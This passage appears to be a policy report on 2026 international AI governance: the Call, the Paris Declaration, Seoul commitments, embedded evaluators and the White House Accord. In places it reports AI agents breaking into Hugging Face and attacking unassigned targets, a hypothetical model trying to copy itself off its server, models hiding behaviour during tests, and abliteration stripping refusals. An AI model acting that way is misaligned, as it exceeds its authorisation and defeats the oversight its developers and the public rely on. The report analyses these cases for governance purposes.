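The IAEA's history is only partly encouraging. The agency began work in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, which is fast for an international institution. But Eisenhower led the country with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union also joined at the start. Stubb and Støre don't have the backing of the United States or China, the corresponding powers in AI. Reporter.gr notes that the governments pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly lead countries that use AI but don't host its top developers, and that many analysts expect a global standards body to achieve little without American and Chinese support.

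Others have proposed different bodies. Carney has suggested one for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. OpenAI has asked for an international organisation through which countries could coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On paper, OpenAI has asked for a stronger institution than the leaders did, although theirs would oversee OpenAI. Companies can support such a power more easily while no government is close to creating it.

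### The G7, the G20 and the pace of development

Støre would also be glad to see smaller groups of countries take up the issue, namely the G7 and the G20 under Britain's forthcoming presidency, because he considers them more focused than the UN. Britain seems willing. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. This might explain why Britain did not sign the Call, since a broker may not want to start with one side's text.

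Agreement would be harder to win in the G7 and the G20 than their size suggests. Only two of the G7's seven countries, Canada and Germany, signed the Call at launch. Five of the G20's 19 member countries signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. But the United States, China, India and Japan all belong to the G20, so a deal there would include most of the countries missing from the Call. The G7 doesn't include China, so it is better suited to coordinating testing among allies than to reaching a worldwide agreement.

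The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development (InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, 2026). This was sensible if they hoped to win over Washington and Beijing, which had both rejected calls to slow down. Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both countries' interests. He said that neither he nor Støre took an apocalyptic view of AI, and that his main worries were AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous weapons.

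Their position on speed is less clear than that suggests. In the Finnish press release, Støre said that the development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it. Stubb says in the same release that people can compete, cooperate or withdraw, but in the Norwegian version quoted by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, the last option is to slow development down. He prefers cooperation in both versions.

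Mandatory testing could slow companies down, whatever the leaders say about pace. If a proper evaluation takes three months and a company wants to release a new model every two, it must either wait or test less thoroughly. The leaders do not say how long a test should take or whether a company must wait for the results.

### Enforcing existing law instead

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch welcomed the effort to protect society but would rather see governments enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies, and argued that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if company heads faced prison or their firms faced fines in the billions.

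An NRK interviewer asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what a call would change. He said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries are doing the most advanced research. He did not claim that a call would change much. This is a fair answer for Norway, which cannot inspect a laboratory in California, but less so for the United States, which can, or for the EU, which can set conditions for access to a large market.

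Spielkamp's plan has other difficulties. Laws against computer attacks generally require intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show that executives intended a break-in by an agent that escaped from a test. Prosecution also starts after the damage is done, while testing is meant to find the danger first. A court or regulator would also need evidence of what the model could do and what the company knew. Independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, which the leaders ask for, would help provide it.

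A government can enforce its existing laws while it negotiates new ones, so the two approaches do not really compete. Spielkamp's criticism would be strongest if signatories used the search for a global institution as a reason to delay enforcement at home. The Commission and the eight EU countries that signed at launch are the most important to watch for such delay, because they already have legislation to enforce.

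Nicolas Moës took a position between these two. He directs The Future Society, one of the two non-profits that manage the Red Lines campaign. According to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*, he told NBC News that no government can regulate frontier AI alone, but that keeping control of it will take diplomatic, political and financial capital as well as statements.

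### The Secretary-General and the Scientific Panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warmly welcomed the Call on 21 September. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), he mentioned only the proposal for an international institution, the part in which the UN would have the largest role. Five days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

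The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief the same day, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres invited outside experts to engage with the panel, including those from the frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes. The panel will need these experts because the laboratories hold most of the evidence about how their models behave.

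The panel's analysis of loss of control supports the leaders' concern but raises a problem for mandatory testing, their main remedy. If agents can learn to hide what they do, as the panel fears, a model might behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Regulators would then also have to require monitoring after release, which the leaders do not explicitly ask for.

The panel could help define the missing thresholds, because it can describe warning signs without having to negotiate their political consequences. Its remit excludes military AI, so it cannot address autonomous weapons, one of Stubb's three worries.

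### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

The leaders ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms", which presumably include the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others to discuss common approaches. Both grew out of the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed to in 2024, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres appealed for far-reaching worldwide controls. He said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially the safety of children, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Dialogue is better suited to broad appeals like this than to deciding what a hacking test should measure, which needs a small group of specialists with access to the models.

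The Security Council took up AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. France had asked it to focus on AI and security. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made more concrete suggestions, including an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system of evaluations to track AI progress worldwide. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected new structures of global governance, a day after Trump dismissed any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

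The ban would probably be the easier of Amodei's suggestions for the Council to accept, because all five permanent members already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing such weapons by any means. A ban might add little for the same reason. The convention has no inspectors, so the new element would be the evaluations, which would require American and Chinese companies to show outsiders what their models can do.

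The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, which makes it the most powerful route to binding rules. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution, and none of them had signed the Call at its launch. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which could vote to start negotiations on an institution or set up a modest body itself, but it could not force a developer to open its models to inspection. Leaders from 20 of the UN's 193 member states had signed at the launch, so supporters would also need to win over many more countries. The New Delhi declaration attracted 87 endorsers by leaving out testing, and diplomats seeking a majority for the new institution would be tempted to leave out verification.

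## The November 2026 Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the launch of the Call, a few heads of government and the leaders of about ten AI companies signed a declaration at a meeting chaired by French President Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The main novelty is that companies signed it, which probably also explains much of its cautious wording.

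### From Evian to Paris

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June 2026. On the last day they had a working lunch with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Much of the talk about AI at Evian concerned access. A week earlier, President Trump had told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models for national security reasons. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use such models anyway. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity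 and jobs.

Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that Macron called regulation "imperative". Altman told the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. He also wanted an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American radio station WOKV.

France then tried to create a similar forum within the G7. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two meetings with her G7 counterparts in September and October, seeking a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States declined. Le Hénanff told the French Senate that Washington wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the others to wait for the results of its assessment. An anonymous White House official called the plan vague and worried about needless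 bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe. After a ministers' video meeting on 20 October, France could publish only a summary in its own name.

The November meeting looks like a way around that refusal, since Macron no longer needed all seven countries to agree. France seems to have arranged it in a hurry. The Japanese government received its invitation only late the previous week, according to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*.

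About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as executives from seven companies, UN and OECD representatives, and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. This list comes from the French presidency, as reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response.

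That claim is true if read narrowly. Companies had agreed with governments on safety testing at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the UK recorded the agreement in its own chair's statement. Hugging Face had signed the Paris summit statement of February 2025 alongside dozens of states, but made no promises about safety testing. This time the head of a government and the head of OpenAI signed the same promises about testing, shutdown and incident reports. A Norwegian or Canadian official who wants access to a model can now remind the company of its signature. But the companies had to be willing to sign every line that applied to them.

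### A common framework for evaluation

The signatories' first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". They want it to concentrate on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on the dangers of models that act more autonomously or pursue goals their makers did not intend, including loss of control.

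The Paris Declaration says that technical standards and evaluation tools "would" support the framework, but does not say who should write them. It also recognises that existing networks, including the international network of AI institutes, can help make test results more comparable. Unlike the Call, it does not demand mandatory testing before release.

The declaration's most practical promise is that the signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and create a shared public repository. If every entry gave the test harness, the number of runs, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were on, a reader could tell whether two scores measured the same thing. Nobody can do that reliably with the reports companies publish now. But the signatories have not yet specified the format, and they say only that the repository "could" include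 items such as benchmarking tools, testers' protocols and stress-test results.

The declaration also leaves open who decides which results are too sensitive to publish. Some secrecy is necessary because detailed hacking results could help a real attacker, but this reason for withholding results is strongest for the worst ones. If each company judges its own findings, the repository could fill with tests that models passed, and a reader might conclude that frontier models are safer than they are. A neutral body could reduce this problem by reading the withheld results and publishing a rating, but the declaration contains no such arrangement.

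In the Dutch copy of the declaration, the signatories list verification among the areas where they urgently need "tangible and immediate results". The word is missing from the same sentence in the copy that Canada released a day earlier, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Even in the Dutch version, none of the commitments lets one government check whether another is complying.

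### Accountability and the power to shut down

The strongest language concerns accountability. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with national authorities in charge and independent evaluators involved. However, "competent national authorities" must have established or recognised these standards, so a company in a country without any has nothing to comply with. If two countries recognise different standards, both can claim to honour the declaration while moving away from the common framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all based in the United States, whose government did not sign. The declaration also does not specify which country's authorities count when a company sells its models in many countries.

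Developers of frontier models also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. ABC Color, summarising the French presidency's communiqué, reports that they will do so publicly. The declaration does not include the word "publicly" in that promise, so a confidential briefing to a regulator might be enough.

The developers' promise on independent evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Either qualification alone would give a company plenty of room. The reference to existing practices is the most restrictive, because it lets a company treat the access it already gives as the limit. An evaluator who had too little time with the last model could not use the declaration to insist on more time with the next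 one.

The most valuable part of the text for human control is the developers' promise to have mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and while their own staff are using it. This covers the months of internal use that the pre-deployment testing demanded in the Call could miss. The promise would cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

A working switch would not have been enough in that case, because OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after it had ended. The developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring, which might have caught the intrusion earlier. They promise to build the switch but do not say when they would use it. Their examples of a fail-safe include "restrictions", which could leave a model running. The promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have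 downloaded. It would be unreasonable to ask Mistral to switch off a model on a stranger's computer, so open-weight models need some other safeguard.

Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration" in open models, a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They say it is important to address this risk while keeping the models' benefits, but promise nothing specific.

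Governments recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. If an AI agent run by a company in California broke into a hospital's computers in Finland, the hospital would need to know whom to sue and where. The signatories want such laws both to protect victims and to give AI companies legal certainty. Those aims could conflict, since a low cap on damages would give companies certainty at the victims' expense.

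### Incident reports and early warning

The signatories say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and call rapid alerts "essential". They recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements so that everyone classifies incidents in the same way and shares news of serious ones quickly. They recognise only the value of "exploring whether" a new cooperation mechanism would help, and what it might cover. A government could therefore satisfy the declaration on this point by studying the question and deciding that a mechanism would not help.

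The Paris Declaration is more careful than the Call about what should be reported. Besides serious cyberattacks and failures of control, it mentions "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include an escape from a sandbox that did no damage. It also asks companies to warn each other, as well as governments. This could have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic and Meta both left test environments open to the internet by mistake. The company that found the error first could have told the others what to look for.

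Governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to provide secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A signatory without such protection would have to change its law or set up an office to receive the reports. But many of the people with the most to report work in the United States, and Norway could not easily protect the job of an engineer in San Francisco who used its channel.

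### What a company could decline to do

An example makes the effect of these qualifications clearer. Suppose a company that signed the declaration is training a new model, and the model tries to copy itself to another server without permission. The engineers stop the run, adjust the training and start again. They decide the incident was not serious and do not tell other companies or any government.

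The company then uses the model internally for four months. A government institute asks to test it, but the company refuses because their existing arrangement covers only models nearly ready for release. Shortly before the launch, the company hires an outside firm and gives it five days to test a version with all safeguards switched on. The firm still finds that the model can break into simulated company networks. The company treats the details as sensitive and publishes a short notice that the model has "advanced cyber capabilities". It releases the model on schedule in countries whose authorities have not yet recognised any safety standard.

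A critic might say that the company should have reported the attempted copying as a precursor signal, and that five days of testing was too short for the risk. The company could reply that the wording leaves both points to its own judgement. It had a way to stop the model, disclosed a known risk and supported an outside evaluation, so it would be hard to show a clear breach. It would have broken its commitments if it had hidden the hacking ability from everyone or trained the model with no means of stopping it. Those minimum duties are worth having, but many people who read that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a safety declaration would probably expect more.

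### Who signed

The two governments' lists do not agree.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, except for Sakana AI |
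| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The declaration was open to new signatures, which could explain a longer list the next day, but Japan did not sign. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said so on 10 November, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Ziegler (2026) reports the same in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

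The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so someone may have copied the list of participants by mistake. That would cast doubt on the British and Sierra Leonean signatures too. Downing Street's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions Andy Burnham's offer of help from the UK's AI Security Institute but not a signature. Six signatories are therefore certain. The British signature is unconfirmed, though it would matter most because of the institute's experience.

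All six had already backed the Call, if press reports that France joined it in September are correct. Macron therefore brought in companies rather than new governments. Fifteen of the 20 countries that signed the Call at its launch appear on neither list, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, though their leaders were not among those reported at the meeting.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, as cash.ch also reports, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit pointed out. Hassabis had been at the lunch in Evian, so Google almost certainly knew about the initiative. No Chinese company is on either list. Several signatories are not known for frontier models. Synthesia, for example, makes software for producing videos with artificial presenters. The declaration does not define a frontier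 model, so a smaller company could sign it and maintain that the developers' promises do not apply to its products.

Macron wrote after the meeting that "we secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This was an exaggeration, because Japan and the United States took part but did not sign.

### Japan's reasons

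Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, told the meeting that loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks were new security challenges that countries had to face together. In a post reproduced in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026), she added that countries could take various approaches to making frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight. Kihara said Japan was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any approach.

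This objection to the text is not very convincing, because the declaration already lets each country's authorities choose the standards they recognise. Japan may have had too little time to study a document it had learned about a few days earlier. It also has its own framework to promote, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched during its G7 presidency in 2023. Takaichi said Japan would encourage other countries to use that process, was revising its own AI legislation, and wanted to host an AI summit soon. Those plans give Japan some reason not to commit early to a French text.

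### No deadline, and little action so far

The French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026), and neither does the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Red Lines campaign, said the text lacks teeth.

A company that ignored its promises might still face legal action in its own country. In a case like California's against OpenAI, a lawyer could cite the declaration as one more public assurance. The shutdown promise would be the most useful, because a court could establish whether the mechanism existed. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to support outside evaluation "as appropriate".

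By early December the signatories did not appear to have opened the repository, agreed on a format for test results or begun a joint study of the incident mechanism. Four weeks is a short time for any of these, but without a deadline it is hard to say when they would be late. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore closer work between their AI bodies. Their agreement partly overlaps with the declaration, though the two governments could have made it without the declaration.

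Burnham is more interested in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 members to agree a compact on AI, and he set out principles that included human control and independent verification. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thinks, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

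One person familiar with the British discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", roughly what Macron had already assembled. Burnham will probably start with private talks rather than a public proposal when he takes over the presidency from Trump in December, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarizes Politico's reporting.

France also intended to raise its testing group with the G7 again in December. It has little time left to do so as chair, because the United States takes over the presidency in January.

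## What AI companies support and what they have promised

The AI companies that signed in Paris had made similar promises before. Sixteen companies, including developers from the United States, Europe and China, agreed to safety commitments around the Seoul summit in May 2024. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to make some of these promises compulsory.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the first signatories. Meta and xAI also signed. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and there were 20 signatories by February 2025.

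Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models and at what threshold it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Total Telecom reported that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, sorts the promises into three outcomes: companies should manage severe risks, answer for how they do it, and be open with outsiders about their methods.

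The promise to hold back a dangerous model can be less strict than it sounds, because each company wrote its own framework and chose its own tests and thresholds. A company could set its threshold so high that none of its planned models would reach it.

### Checking whether companies kept their word

Doubts about such promises arose before the Seoul summit began. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

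In December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing frameworks, the American non-profit METR, which evaluates frontier models, listed 12 companies that had published one. All 12 were among the 20 Seoul signatories. This count does not measure whether a framework's thresholds are sensible or whether staff follow it.

A more detailed study, Wang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used a rubric to score 16 companies on eight older pledges, which companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

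The scores reflect only what companies disclosed publicly. A company would get a zero if it guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing, and might score higher than its practice deserves if it described its precautions well. The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security, though poor disclosure also breaks the spirit of promises companies made to win public trust.

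Companies also decide when to disclose and which models to cover. In 2025 Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier one, according to Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Anthropic publishes far more, with reports that run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted this sentence as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete.

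Outside testers have the same problem to a lesser degree. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning, which is good access by industry standards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post, but readers could not know whether it had changed anything.

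The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly check whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the released version blocked all verified high-severity attempts to get round its cyber safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only the company's word for this. The institute was willing and competent to test the safeguards, so more expertise would not have helped.

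In its progress report, METR (2025) planned to regularly assess each company as a whole, rather than single models, for the risk that it might lose control of its AI. METR would then combine these assessments into a public report on the industry. This approach suits the Seoul commitments better than model tests do, because the commitments concern how a company behaves. But METR expected to rely partly on information it requested from the companies, which they could refuse to provide.

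### Promises that companies changed

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known example because other companies copied the idea of having such a policy. Under the policy, Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels and applies stronger safeguards at each higher level. It originally promised to define the fourth level by the time it had a model at the third.

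In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not defined the fourth level, as it had promised to do. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later said that its current policy contained thresholds for the fourth level. The policy did not contain the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had also promised in 2023.

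This change was fairly small, and Anthropic had documented it in a marked-up PDF on its website. The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the third version of the company's policy dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

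A respectable argument for this is that if the most careful company stops while its rivals carry on, a less careful company will soon have the most capable model. But any company in a close race can use this argument, and pressure to cut corners is greatest in close races. Under the new policy, Anthropic might have to pause only when it was comfortably ahead and a pause would do it the least harm.

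Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He had not necessarily contradicted himself, since a company may be unwilling to slow down alone and still want everyone to slow down together. But this position means that Anthropic's own policy offers little protection in a race, and that much depends on whether governments act.

### OpenAI and Anthropic ask for laws

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked for binding rules after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. The rules would cover only the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and start-ups would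 be exempt.

OpenAI had been moving towards this for some months. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on existing state laws, with the American AI institute as the main government body for frontier safety. The September text is firmer about legal duties and stopping development. Lehane also says OpenAI will argue for "compatible international approaches" to measuring what models can do, keeping them under human control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the plan resembles the one the European Union had just agreed to scale back.

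One of Lehane's proposals would have applied to OpenAI's own conduct. It would require a developer whose model breaks into another organisation's protected systems during a test to notify that organisation promptly in writing. The duty is narrow, but a regulator could enforce it without first deciding how to measure a model's abilities.

Lehane also wants the laboratories to write industry standards together without waiting for the government, starting with standards for how they monitor their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. The Forum could help by agreeing on a common method of risk assessment, but it has no authority over companies outside it.

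Anthropic's position has changed faster. In January 2026 the company still wanted to start with laws requiring transparency, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

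Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules stand in the way. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check that the other was complying. Amodei does not want to stop training models. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. This could make an understanding with authoritarian governments harder to negotiate.

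*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and regulate the pace of frontier AI more generally. The speed limits are the most novel part and probably the hardest to write, since a regulator would need to measure how much of the research an AI system was doing.

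Employees had called for something similar before their bosses did. More than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter calling for tools to pace automated AI research. Amodei linked to the letter and named his goal after it. The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than his.

### Evaluators inside the company

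Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan, embedded evaluators, without waiting for a law or for other companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator is supposed to have roughly the access of an employee all year, and to watch how the company trains and runs its models as well as test the finished product. This could expose problems that a short test before release would miss, such as agents misbehaving during training.

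Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave the first details on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

The terms on publication are better than those of METR's earlier work for OpenAI. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR must do so without revealing the redacted information.

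METR is the only evaluator with such terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

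The company agreed to these terms only after difficult talks. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. This fear is partly reasonable, since details of how a company trains a model are valuable to competitors. But those details may also explain why a model behaves dangerously, so an evaluator who cannot mention them may have to publish a conclusion without the evidence for it.

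Anthropic says evaluators must be independent, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm that sells AI services. Whether Accenture meets the rule would depend on how much other business the two companies do together.

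The arrangement is modelled on bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

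Krell is right about the numbers, but Anthropic could fix that by admitting more evaluators. Another difference from banking is harder to fix. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings. METR has a strong position for an outside evaluator, but it is still there at Anthropic's invitation.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the original pledges excellent but thinks they have not fully held up in practice, because the laboratories have withheld full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. That criticism is fair for the model architecture, but six outsiders with access to internal systems and a right to publish will still know much more than anyone who relies on the company's reports.

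### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding".

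Each company agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, and ensures that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

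The commitment on hacking is the most demanding because it concerns results. If a company's agents broke into another company like Hugging Face, it could not claim to have kept its word just because it had held the right meetings. The board committee is also useful because directors who have received a written warning would find it hard to claim later that they had not been told.

The outside auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company planned to check its agents' activity once a week and did so, an auditor could give it a clean report, even though agents can do a great deal of damage in a week. The auditor would need an agreed standard to say that the plan itself was inadequate.

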